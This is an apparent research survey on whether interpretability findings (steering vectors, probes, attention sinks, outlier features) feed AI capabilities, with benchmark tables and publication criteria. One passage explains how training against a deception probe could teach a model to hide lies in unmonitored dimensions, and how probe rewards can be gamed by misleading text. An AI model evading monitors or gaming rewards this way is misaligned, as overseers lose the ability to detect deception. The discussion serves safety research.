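*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early comparison of steering methods. It covered two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and used sets of 500 concepts. For each concept, the researchers applied each method while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model mention the concept in every sentence but ignore the question.

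These are the average scores over the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
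| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting matched or beat every other method. It did 50% better in the larger model than in the smaller one, while steering with a difference of averages did no better. The result for fine-tuning all weights is less reliable than the others because it covers only 20 concepts. A vector trained to make the desired text more likely did at least twice as well as a difference of averages, so much of the weakness of simple steering may come from how people compute the vector.

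The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts. AxBench measured how often each method scored a text containing the concept higher than one without it. A difference of averages did so about 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for asking a language model and 70 percent for a sparse autoencoder feature. However, a classifier that only counts words reached 91 percent, so scoring well didn't require much insight into the model.

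*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench was an unfair test of sparse autoencoders because language models had labelled the autoencoders' features badly. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained behind prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches, after excluding features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, whereas AxBench's methods had to work for concepts from a fixed list. The result shows that some sparse autoencoder features steer well, but a developer may not find one for a particular concept.

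Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters for judging how well researchers understand a model's internals, but less for judging usefulness, since products run on models trained this way.

*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent test posted on the Alignment Forum, compared prompting with Auto Steer, Goodfire's method for choosing features automatically, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Auto Steer produced less coherent answers than prompting, with less of the desired behaviour. Combining the two produced the desired behaviour most strongly, but the loss of coherence remained. The test covered only ten steering goals, but it used a much larger model than AxBench did and its results agree with AxBench's.

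### The *Science* study and its capability gains

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a preprint by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues, reports that steering can improve a model's capabilities beyond what standard prompting achieves. *Science* published the study in February 2026.

The study computes its vectors differently. For each concept, the researchers train a predictor f that estimates from a hidden state whether the concept is present. They then find the direction in which small changes to the hidden state affect the prediction most. Formally, it is the top eigenvector of

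M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the hidden state. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a "conspiracy theorist" vector, which the researchers computed from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. They did this for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 chip.

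The reported capability gains are in narrow tasks. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* mentions translating code from Python to C++. In a related test in the preprint, the researchers asked models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to restate Python programs and steered them towards JavaScript. Of the 15 top-rated translations they checked, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, and the last worked after they deleted a stray bracket. The test shows that the new way of computing steering vectors works better than older ones, but not that steering a model towards JavaScript works better than asking for it.

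The *Science* study and AxBench don't necessarily conflict. AxBench contains tasks like making a model write about baseball, for which a prompt is enough. Steering might help more when a model has an ability that instructions don't reliably bring out, and a few such cases could exist even if the average over 500 concepts is low. The *Science* study also found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards, although the 2023 rules of thumb treated steering as less dangerous than other interpretability research.

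It isn't clear whether steering will keep working as models improve. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were more steerable. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports the opposite from a test of whether steering could make models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Small models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Adopting a mood or a persona, unlike calling a caracara an owl, doesn't require a model to contradict a fact, and larger models may be harder to steer away from facts. Beaglehole and colleagues couldn't test closed commercial models, so neither result covers the most capable systems.

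As in AxBench, detection worked better than steering. The preprint compared detectors based on Llama-3.3-70B's activations with the answers that the same model and GPT-4o gave to direct questions. The scores combine precision and recall, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Task | Detector reading activations | Asking the same model | Asking GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
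| Spotting toxic messages | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Spotting untruthful answers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The detector's advantage ranges from very large to almost none. Where it is large, the activations contain information missing from the model's answers, which developers can use to train a model as well as to monitor it.

### Changing hidden states during training

Representation fine-tuning trains a small edit to a model's hidden states instead of changing its weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The edit resembles a steering vector that adapts to its input. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired the method. In AxBench, it beat LoRA, the usual method for efficient fine-tuning, on both models tested. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and several of their AxBench co-authors had also developed representation fine-tuning, so they were testing their own method. They meant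 it to be a practical alternative to LoRA, so any gain in efficiency was intended.

Anthropic researchers proposed preventative steering in 2025 as a safety method to keep fine-tuning from accidentally strengthening unwanted character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. The method uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for such traits. The vector for the unwanted trait is added during training and removed afterwards. If the new data would train the model to flatter users, the added vector already supplies the flattery, so training changes the weights less. Removing the vector should then remove most of the flattery. The method can only work to the extent that the vector captures the trait.

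### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score an answer to a maths problem cheaply, but checking a long biography for invented facts is far more expensive because the checker has to search the web for every claim. The researchers, all at Goodfire, trained probes to imitate this kind of checker at a small fraction of the cost.

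They gave Gemma-3-12B about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, marked each factual claim in Gemma's answers as supported or not. They used these labels and Gemma's activations to train one probe to find claims in a text and another to estimate whether a claim is a hallucination.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a separate context and asks Gemma to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Two more probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is a product:

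reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance. Because the reward terms are multiplied, an unreadable response gets almost no reward even if the probe gives it a high score. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the correct fact, so the team also adjusted the rewards to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

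- Ten points came from the trained model inventing less in its first draft.
- Thirteen points came from successful corrections and retractions.
- Thirty-five points came from placing these corrections in the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

So only the first ten points remain if a developer deploys the trained model without the probes. With the probes and corrections in place, the untrained model cut hallucinations by roughly 31 percent, so about half of the total effect was available without reinforcement learning.

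The trained model hallucinated less while making about as many claims as the original, averaging 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. With corrections placed in the text, the average fell to 59.1, a drop too small to explain much of the improvement. The trained model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than a point.

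The detector caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, which was one of the main limits. The model corrected 22 percent of the detected hallucinations, properly retracted 36 percent, and handled the other 42 percent badly.

The strongest result is the probes' low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The probes were also better than Gemma at choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the attempts itself. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its written grades.

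Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so the probes could have learned Gemini's errors, and the evaluation would not have revealed them. The team checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

Reducing hallucinations makes a model both safer and more useful, so this work doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. The reward also takes little compute, which is a more general efficiency gain. Prasad and colleagues want to apply the same method to flattery, which is mainly a safety problem, and to shortening a model's reasoning without making its answers worse. The second use would be a deliberate capabilities gain from interpretability, because it would lower the cost of running reasoning models.

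### The dispute over intentional design

Goodfire presents this work as an early step in a larger programme. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guesswork, in which developers choose data, train a model, test it, and adjust the data if they don't like the result. Under what it calls intentional design, developers would look at what each example is about to teach the model and choose which parts to keep.

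The essay's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire estimates how much an example would change each sparse autoencoder feature:

effect on a feature = average over tokens of z · (v · g)

where v is the feature's direction, z is its strength at that token, and g is the gradient, which describes how training would push the hidden state there. A developer could read the labels of the most affected features and decide to keep the maths and reject the pirate. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might make this choice for every example.

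Goodfire expects this to help with alignment, since developers often fail to foresee what else their data will teach. It also expects models to learn more from each example, because a written comment contains far more information than a single score. Learning from fewer examples is a capability gain. The safety researchers of 2023 worried about causing such gains by accident, but Goodfire is pursuing them deliberately. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, and it focuses on alignment methods because other companies seem to be racing towards one.

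The main objection is that training on a detector's output makes the detector unreliable. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two dimensions, and a model represents a lie as (5, 0). If training penalises a high probe score, the model could learn to represent the lie as (0, 5) and use the second dimension in later layers. It would lie as often as before, but the probe would read 0. Developers would lose a way to catch the lie and might believe they had fixed the problem. This matters beyond a single probe because many safety researchers hope to use a model's internals to find out whether it is deceiving them.

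Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. *Features as Rewards* runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Moving the representation of a lie to another dimension of the trained model doesn't raise the reward, because the probes don't read that model's activations during training. The model can still earn an undeserved reward by writing something that misleads the frozen copy, such as a false correction in a confident tone. The legibility and relevance scores rule out some misleading text, but probably not confident false corrections.

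After training, the reward probes selected corrections equally well whether they read the frozen model or the trained one, though this comparison used a single training run. The probes that detect hallucinations also still worked on the trained model, but they had faced less pressure because training never directly rewarded or penalised their scores. The run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimization might change the outcome. A frozen copy is also likely to become less reliable for judging the trained model as the two diverge, which would matter more in a long training run at a large company.

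A frozen probe doesn't protect the more ambitious plan of choosing what a model learns from each example. Critics argue that training pressure will move into parts of the model that nobody has labelled or fully understood. One of Goodfire's results partly supports them. When it simply removed the pirate directions from the gradient, the model still learned pirate speech another way. Goodfire says that training has not yet got around its other methods, and describes its approach as not fighting the training process. Preventative steering, which Goodfire cites as an inspiration, follows the same principle by supplying the unwanted trait instead of penalising it.

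Another objection is that an interpretability tool becomes less useful for final safety tests if developers have already used it in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using interpretability as an independent check on finished models. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and final testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they run at every step. A final test happens once, so developers could use much more thorough methods, including AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

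This would help only if the tools fail in different ways. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. A model that learns during training to hide something from one sparse autoencoder might also hide it from the next. Goodfire is more hopeful about methods that rely less on that assumption, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it calls all of these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a frontier model.

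## Citation counts, surveys and expert judgement on how often findings are used

People know about StreamingLLM, H3 and Goodfire's reward probes because they worked. Hardly anyone writes a paper about a finding that engineers ignored, so a list of successes can't show how often findings are used. Measuring that requires a study of the whole field, and the few that exist rely mostly on citations and on what researchers say about their own work.

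### Who cites interpretability papers

The largest study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), covers language-processing research. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues started with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences. They added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Their category "interpretability and analysis" includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so it also covers studies that never look inside a model, such as tests for stereotypes in its output.

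The most reliable count uses only the conference papers, because the conferences sort these by topic themselves. These papers cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and 63 percent of the citations came from papers on other topics. But only about 5 percent of the conference papers were about interpretability, so most of the papers that could have cited this work were on other topics. Interpretability also ranked roughly in the middle of the topics compared on this measure. For the rest of the graph, Mosbach and colleagues used a program to classify each paper by its title and abstract. In a sample they checked by hand, the program missed 58 percent of the interpretability papers, and citations from those papers would wrongly count as coming from other topics.

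Interpretability work accounted for 11.2 percent of references in the conference papers on large language models and 1.3 percent in those on sentiment analysis. By the program's labels, papers on efficient methods were among those that used it most, which fits the history of quantization and caching.

A citation alone doesn't show what the citing paper took from the finding. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, labels citations by purpose. Influential interpretability papers are cited mostly as background and next for their methods, while the most-cited papers in the whole citation graph are cited most often for their methods.

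Orgad and colleagues write that, according to Mosbach's study, most citations to interpretability papers do not credit those papers with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This is plausible given the labels, but Mosbach and colleagues did not count such credits. The closest evidence comes from their reading of the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. They found that over 33 percent of the 456, or at least 150 papers, propose new methods.

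These ten papers were reused a lot, but some of that reuse didn't involve a finding about a model's internals. For example, new methods for reducing bias often cite datasets that test for stereotypes. Pre-training and architecture were less common themes than bias and reasoning. The ten papers are also the most successful of several hundred, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a typical finding.

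Tracing successful engineering work back to its sources suggests a smaller role for interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. This comparison is more useful than the 150 methods for judging capabilities externalities because it starts from work that many people went on to use.

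### What researchers say about their own work

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability. Most respondents agreed that the previous five years of progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible. This matches the cases of quantization and caching, where findings probably let researchers develop methods months sooner.

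Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people outside the field mostly know its famous papers, while those who work in it have also read many average ones.

Answers also varied by area. Interpretability was called very important by 72 percent of respondents for research on bias and by 63 percent for reasoning. For engineering large language models, 47 percent called it somewhat important and 31 percent called it not important, the lowest rating of the five areas in the survey. Most of the efficiency gains from outlier features and attention sinks are in this area.

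Interpretability can also influence people even when they don't copy a specific component from it. Among survey respondents outside the field, 60 percent said it gave them research ideas and 65 percent said it changed how they thought about what models can do. This influence is nearly impossible to trace to a particular method.

The respondents to Mosbach's survey were volunteers, and people who find interpretability useful were probably more likely to answer. *is interpretability for control or for science*, a forum post about a 2025 workshop, describes a panel question whose premise was that outsiders often consider interpretability "not that useful". PhD students made up 41 percent of Mosbach's sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. The survey is therefore better evidence of influence on academic research than of what engineers use.

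### When an insight leads to an action

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by what people do with it. They define an insight as a finding about how a model represents or processes its input, an explanation of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies a model's behaviour. An action is a decision that people make only because of an insight and for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, someone might train a model differently, or a doctor might overrule a model.

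One paper grades interpretability research on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well it tests whether the action helps (validation). Representation fine-tuning scores well on both. The paper's companion website, *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, places most existing work near the bottom of both scales.

A finding with a low grade may still be used later. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study that described feed-forward blocks as memories that look up a value for each key. It recommended no specific action, but other researchers later built on it to edit facts stored in models. Orgad and colleagues also discuss David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research. Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful.

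Hullman questions the need for a new framework in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. In decision theory, information is valuable only if it could change someone's choice, and its value is the expected improvement in the outcome. By this standard, a finding that leads to a compression method three months sooner is worth the savings from three months of cheaper models, however often people cite the finding.

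Orgad's paper reports that 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Reviewers were judging potential, because nobody had yet had time to reuse the work, so the figure doesn't show that the other 78 percent led to something useful. The submissions were also probably more practical than the field's average paper, since the workshop had asked for practical applications, including new architectures informed by interpretability findings.

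The figure could also make the submissions look worse than most reviewers thought they were. If every paper had three reviewers, and each reviewer independently had an 8 percent chance of raising this complaint, 22 percent of papers would get the complaint at least once (1 − 0.92³).

Orgad and colleagues blame the lack of practical impact partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Other machine learning researchers find out quickly from benchmarks whether an idea works, but interpretability has no agreed standard of success. Many studies also use small models or examine the prediction of a single token. They often compare interpretability methods only with one another, and not with prompting or fine-tuning.

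These barriers matter less when the person who makes the observation also needs the fix. Bondarenko's team and Xiao both looked inside a model because it had failed, and they could immediately test whether a fix worked. If Orgad's explanation is right, reuse should be most common in such cases, and the history of outliers and sinks suggests that it is. But people are also least inclined to call this kind of work interpretability.

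### Interpretability or ordinary engineering?

Potts wrote his August 2025 essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. One of the sceptical claims he answers is that interpretability has played no prominent part in AI's progress, from data selection and network design to efficient inference. He first lists counterexamples, the oldest from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find one that became the state of the art on ImageNet. More recent counterexamples include register tokens and the discovery of induction heads. Potts says the list could be very long, though he gives only a few examples.

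His second, much broader argument is that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that the sustained study of attention, including outliers and attention sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements. This analysis may be informal and mixed with intuition and trial and error, but in his view "it is still interpretability work". He gives the example of how transformers represent the order of tokens. The original scheme numbered positions from the start of the text. Researchers studied its weaknesses and developed alternatives that helped make today's long contexts possible.

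The opposing view is that this is ordinary engineering. Someone who plots a model's activations because the model fails in 8 bits is debugging, and engineers would do that even if interpretability had never become a research field. Su and colleagues' survey of attention sinks makes a similar distinction, classifying StreamingLLM as "utilization" and reserving "mechanistic interpretation" for studies of why sinks form. Some respondents to Mosbach's survey went further, saying that good models need only scale and performance and that interpretability helps people understand models, not build them.

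Potts is right that looking inside a model is the same activity whatever the person's job title. But if all analysis of networks counts as interpretability, then almost any improvement that didn't come from blind search came partly from interpretability, and the claim becomes very hard to disprove. His definition also makes the claim less relevant to decisions about secrecy, because safety researchers who withhold their own findings can't stop engineers from investigating why a model breaks.

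The field's own usage does not settle the question either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes Zeiler and Fergus in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although their work predates the term, and says the field's scope is still evolving.

The number of successes depends heavily on the definition. The following table applies two stricter tests to eight of the best-documented cases: whether the researchers mainly wanted to explain models rather than fix or compress one, and whether they identified a causal mechanism, as the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability requires.

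| Finding and later use | Mainly meant to explain models? | Identified a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier features, used in 8-bit methods | Partly | No |
| Rotation removes outliers, used in SpinQuant | Yes | No |
| Attention sinks, used in StreamingLLM | No | Disputed |
| Heads that learn to do nothing, used in the extra softmax term | No | Disputed |
| Outlier patches in images, used in register tokens | No | No |
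| Retrieval heads, used in DuoAttention | Yes | Yes |
| Induction heads, used in H3 | Yes | Yes |
| Concepts as directions, used in representation fine-tuning | Yes | No |

All eight count under Potts's definition. Four clearly pass the first test, and only retrieval heads and induction heads clearly pass the second. Some of these judgements are debatable, but changing one or two would still leave the broad count much larger than the narrow one. Orgad's condition that people would not have acted as they did without the finding would shrink the list further. Even DuoAttention and H3, the two cases that pass both tests, might still have been developed without the findings, only later.

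### Attempts to measure reuse directly

Directly measuring how often findings are used would require taking a random sample of findings, following each for several years, and checking whether later methods depended on it. No study from 2025 or 2026 has clearly done this, though several have done part of it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences. The model classified 76 percent of the papers as claiming to show a concrete benefit in experiments, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88 percent of them. Yet they write that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". Both can be true, because showing a benefit in one's own experiment is much easier than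 getting others to adopt the method.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods. 44 percent said the methods helped significantly and another 32 percent said they helped moderately, but 38 percent had trouble fitting them into an existing workflow. Only four of them (12 percent) had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides very little evidence about the kind of finding that safety researchers worry about.

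*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues individual findings instead of papers, which is closer to the right unit for measuring how often findings are used. A language model extracted 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Each entry can link to earlier work that the finding builds on, is compared with or needs as context. The introduction's claim that findings about older models are "rarely consolidated or reused" is the motivation for building the catalogue, not a result obtained from it.

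The catalogue can't measure reuse in its current form. Each entry lists related work by title and link, so there is no shared record of everything built on a particular finding. The catalogue also selects papers that report findings about models, so it could easily leave out a paper that uses an old finding to build a faster model but reports no new finding.

The survey by Su and colleagues follows one finding, attention sinks, through the literature and sorts the studies into nine kinds of application, including pre-training, efficient inference and long texts. This is good evidence that attention sinks attracted a great deal of further work. But Su and colleagues chose sinks because so many people had studied them, which makes the survey useless for estimating how often an average finding is reused.

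Other recent surveys differ more in tone than in substance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Huang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) groups the uses of mechanistic interpretability under alignment, capability and efficiency, and presents all three as improvements to aim for. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still lists turning insights into better training algorithms as a next step. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports only limited application outside research. Together with Mosbach's results, these surveys suggest that findings often give researchers ideas but rarely become part of widely used systems, though any percentage for either would be a guess.

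### What citations and surveys miss

Use inside companies may be the largest gap in this evidence. OpenAI's sink term is public because the company released gpt-oss with a model card and weights. If a closed model contained the same term, no outsider could count it. Companies may also use probes or activation plots to find faults during training without mentioning them in a paper. A survey with one industry practitioner is not enough to show whether this hidden use is extensive or negligible.

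An idea's influence also becomes harder to trace as it spreads. People who talk about the residual stream or induction heads may not cite the papers that introduced those terms. An engineer could get an idea from a colleague or a blog post and never learn where it came from. In Mosbach's survey, the typical respondent from outside the field used concepts from interpretability "sometimes" in everyday work.

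Mosbach and colleagues started from ACL and EMNLP, and acknowledge that this may miss influential work from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and from Anthropic's blog. Their starting set excludes work such as Elhage's post on outliers, which inspired SpinQuant. Their sample also ends in 2023, before most models with sink terms or gated attention were released.

Courtesy citations inflate the count. Authors may cite a well-known finding to satisfy reviewers or to make a design chosen by trial and error look principled. Semantic Scholar's label for influential citations excludes some of these, but it can't identify findings that authors used only to explain a design afterwards. For example, Qiu and colleagues discuss attention sinks at length, so a citation count would overstate how much research on sinks influenced the design of their gate.

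## What the criteria would have advised, and what happened

Citation counts and surveys describe a whole field, so individual cases are more useful to a researcher deciding whether to publish a particular result. For each finding, one can compare what a publication criterion would have advised on the day it came out with what engineers later did with it.

### Scoring the advice

Scoring a criterion fairly means applying it using only what people knew when the finding was published, then checking whether a significant use followed. A use is significant if someone built a method that works on the thing the finding described and measured a clear gain in efficiency or capability. The criterion is right if it would have advised caution about a finding that had a significant use, or cleared one that didn't. It is wrong if it would have done the opposite, and undetermined if it could reasonably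 have supported either conclusion.

The score depends on which publication is used as the starting point. For outlier features, *BERT Busters* is a better test than the paper by Dettmers and colleagues, which presented the features together with a compression method. *BERT Busters* described outliers a year earlier and did not try to compress anything. For steering, the starting point is Turner and colleagues' 2023 work on activation addition. The other four starting points are the papers that named attention sinks, retrieval heads, massive activations and induction heads.

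Five criteria give advice about individual results:

- Measurement (Hendrycks and Mazeika) advises caution if the work raises general capability without a larger gain in safety.
- Type (Hobbhahn and Chan) advises caution if the insight is foundational.
- Direct help (Nanda) advises caution if the result would directly help a capabilities researcher. Nanda's full test exempts help that comes through better understanding, which would clear nearly everything, so the table leaves out the exemption.
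- Control (the May 2023 rules) advises caution if the work explains a model without offering a way to change it, or makes models cheaper.
- Breadth (Shovelain and Mckernon) advises caution if the result applies widely and not just to one unusual model.

| Finding | Significant use? | Measurement | Type | Direct help | Control | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier features | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
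| Attention sinks | Yes | Right | Undetermined | Right | Right | Right |
| Retrieval heads | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Massive activations | No | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Induction heads | Yes | Undetermined | Right | Undetermined | Right | Right |
| Activation steering | No | Right | Undetermined | Right | Right | Undetermined |

Publishing by default allows every finding to be published, so it doesn't help predict which ones engineers will use. Soares's proposal would also have allowed all six, because Soares thought in 2023 that the field was still far from needing to stop publishing openly.

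### The marks most open to dispute

The outcome for massive activations is the most debatable. Registers and Miller's extra softmax term came out before Sun and colleagues named the phenomenon, and the Qwen team found its attention gate mainly by trial and error. GatedNorm is the best argument for a "yes" because it targets extreme values and is part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but it seems to draw at least as much on research on outliers and sinks. Changing this answer to "yes" would reverse every mark in the row.

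The "yes" for retrieval heads is also rather generous, because DuoAttention relies on the same distinction between heads but finds the important ones by training instead of using Wu's score.

Neither AxBench nor the *Science* study's code translation result shows a clear gain from steering over what developers could already do. In AxBench, representation fine-tuning, a close relative of steering, beat LoRA, which is arguably grounds for giving steering a "yes", but prompting did at least as well. For code translation, the *Science* study compared a new way of steering only with older ones.

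Induction heads get a "yes" because one part of H3 performs the same function as the previous-token head, and H3 predicted text much better than earlier state space models. This advantage nearly disappeared when the models also had attention. The measurement criterion is undetermined because Olsson and colleagues altered the attention formula to test their theory, and the altered one-layer models gained in-context learning. A strict reader of Hendrycks and Mazeika would call that a capability gain, although the models were tiny and the experiment was meant to find a cause.

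The direct-help criterion is hard to test without hindsight. Nanda mentioned induction heads as an example of a direct effect on capabilities in April 2023, but H3 and Hyena were already out by then. There is no good record of what anyone would have predicted in March 2022, when Olsson's paper appeared.

Attention sinks are hard to place in Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking. They occur in nearly all language models, which makes the finding seem foundational, but it describes only where surplus attention goes. *BERT Busters* is easier to rank. In 2021, two odd dimensions out of 768 seemed peculiar to BERT and related models, and researchers did not yet know that outliers increase sharply in larger models.

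The control rules get five of the six findings right, but advising caution about all six would get four right. Chance could also explain the result. A criterion based on a coin toss for each finding would have an 11 percent chance of getting at least five right, and with five such criteria, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one got that many.

Hindsight also affects the rest of the table, because whoever fills it in knows what each finding led to. A better test would be to give the original papers, mixed with random ones from the same year, to researchers who hadn't heard of the later methods. That would be hard for induction heads, since almost everyone in the field knows about them.

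### Two findings not chosen for their success

All six findings are in the table because people reused them or tried to, and this selection favours criteria that advise caution. Two other findings are useful for comparison because people made predictions about them in 2023 without knowing the outcome.

Nanda's analysis of modular addition is one. Nanda studied a small transformer that first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to add numbers correctly, a delayed jump known as grokking. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The network could do this with multiplications because

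cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

In their proposal, Hobbhahn and Chan quoted Nanda as saying that it would be surprising if this work were directly useful for capabilities. Shovelain and Mckernon also thought direct applications were unlikely.

By then, Poli and colleagues had already thanked Nanda for the modular addition analysis in the acknowledgements of the Hyena paper, a capabilities paper. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a September 2023 forum post about H3, quotes those acknowledgements, which also name the original grokking paper and Olsson's paper. Poli and colleagues don't explain there what they took from the modular addition analysis or the grokking paper, and researchers had used small artificial tasks to study networks long before either. This is weak evidence of use, for the same reasons as the rest of the acknowledgement.

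*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that large models also add using waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies give the rough size of the answer, mostly in the feed-forward blocks, while high frequencies determine properties such as whether it is odd or even, mostly in attention. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the low frequencies and were less accurate. Giving an untrained model the number embeddings of a pre-trained one restored its performance, which was a good reason to try improving arithmetic by building such embeddings by hand.

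Engineers have since done so. A method called FoNE puts a whole number into one token using sines and cosines. The numerical encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) is similar, and its description credits "Fourier-style number representations" as the inspiration. For each of a set of periods T, it computes

cos(2π|x| / T) and sin(2π|x| / T)

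By default, the encoder uses 16 periods, the powers of ten from 0.001 to a trillion. Each period gives two features, for a total of 32, and the encoder adds information about the number's size and sign. For T = 10, the two values give the number's position on the ten-step dial.

If this work derives from Nanda's, then both predictions from 2023 were too confident. But researchers could have reached the idea in other ways. The original transformer already used sines and cosines to mark the positions of tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers, Gated DeltaNet models and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network), and even in how often each number occurs in text. Anyone who analysed number embeddings could have found these patterns. The paper also proves that a strong pattern with period 10 doesn't guarantee that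 a simple classifier can identify a number's last digit. If the numbers that share a last digit are scattered widely enough, the classifier does little better than the 10 percent accuracy of guessing.

The practical value of these encodings is also still disputed. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) praises FoNE for turning addition into a simple operation on the encoded numbers, but concludes that neither FoNE nor its rival xVal, which scales a single number token by the value, meets its requirements for a good encoding. Nothing public suggests that a leading model uses either. Modular addition therefore gets a "no" for now, although the general technique may yet prove useful in an unforeseen way, as Shovelain and Mckernon allowed.

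Superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions, is the other comparison case. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that a breakthrough on it might cut transformers' computation tenfold, but added in a footnote that this depended on the kind of solution. They expected smaller savings from a sparse coding scheme, which lists the features active in a given text, than from an insight that let people decode features everywhere in a network. One commenter on the H3 post expected the safety benefits of a solution to come before the harms, and so thought it would do more harm than good unless very powerful AI arrived soon. Nanda thought the problem was important enough to justify the risk of advancing capabilities.

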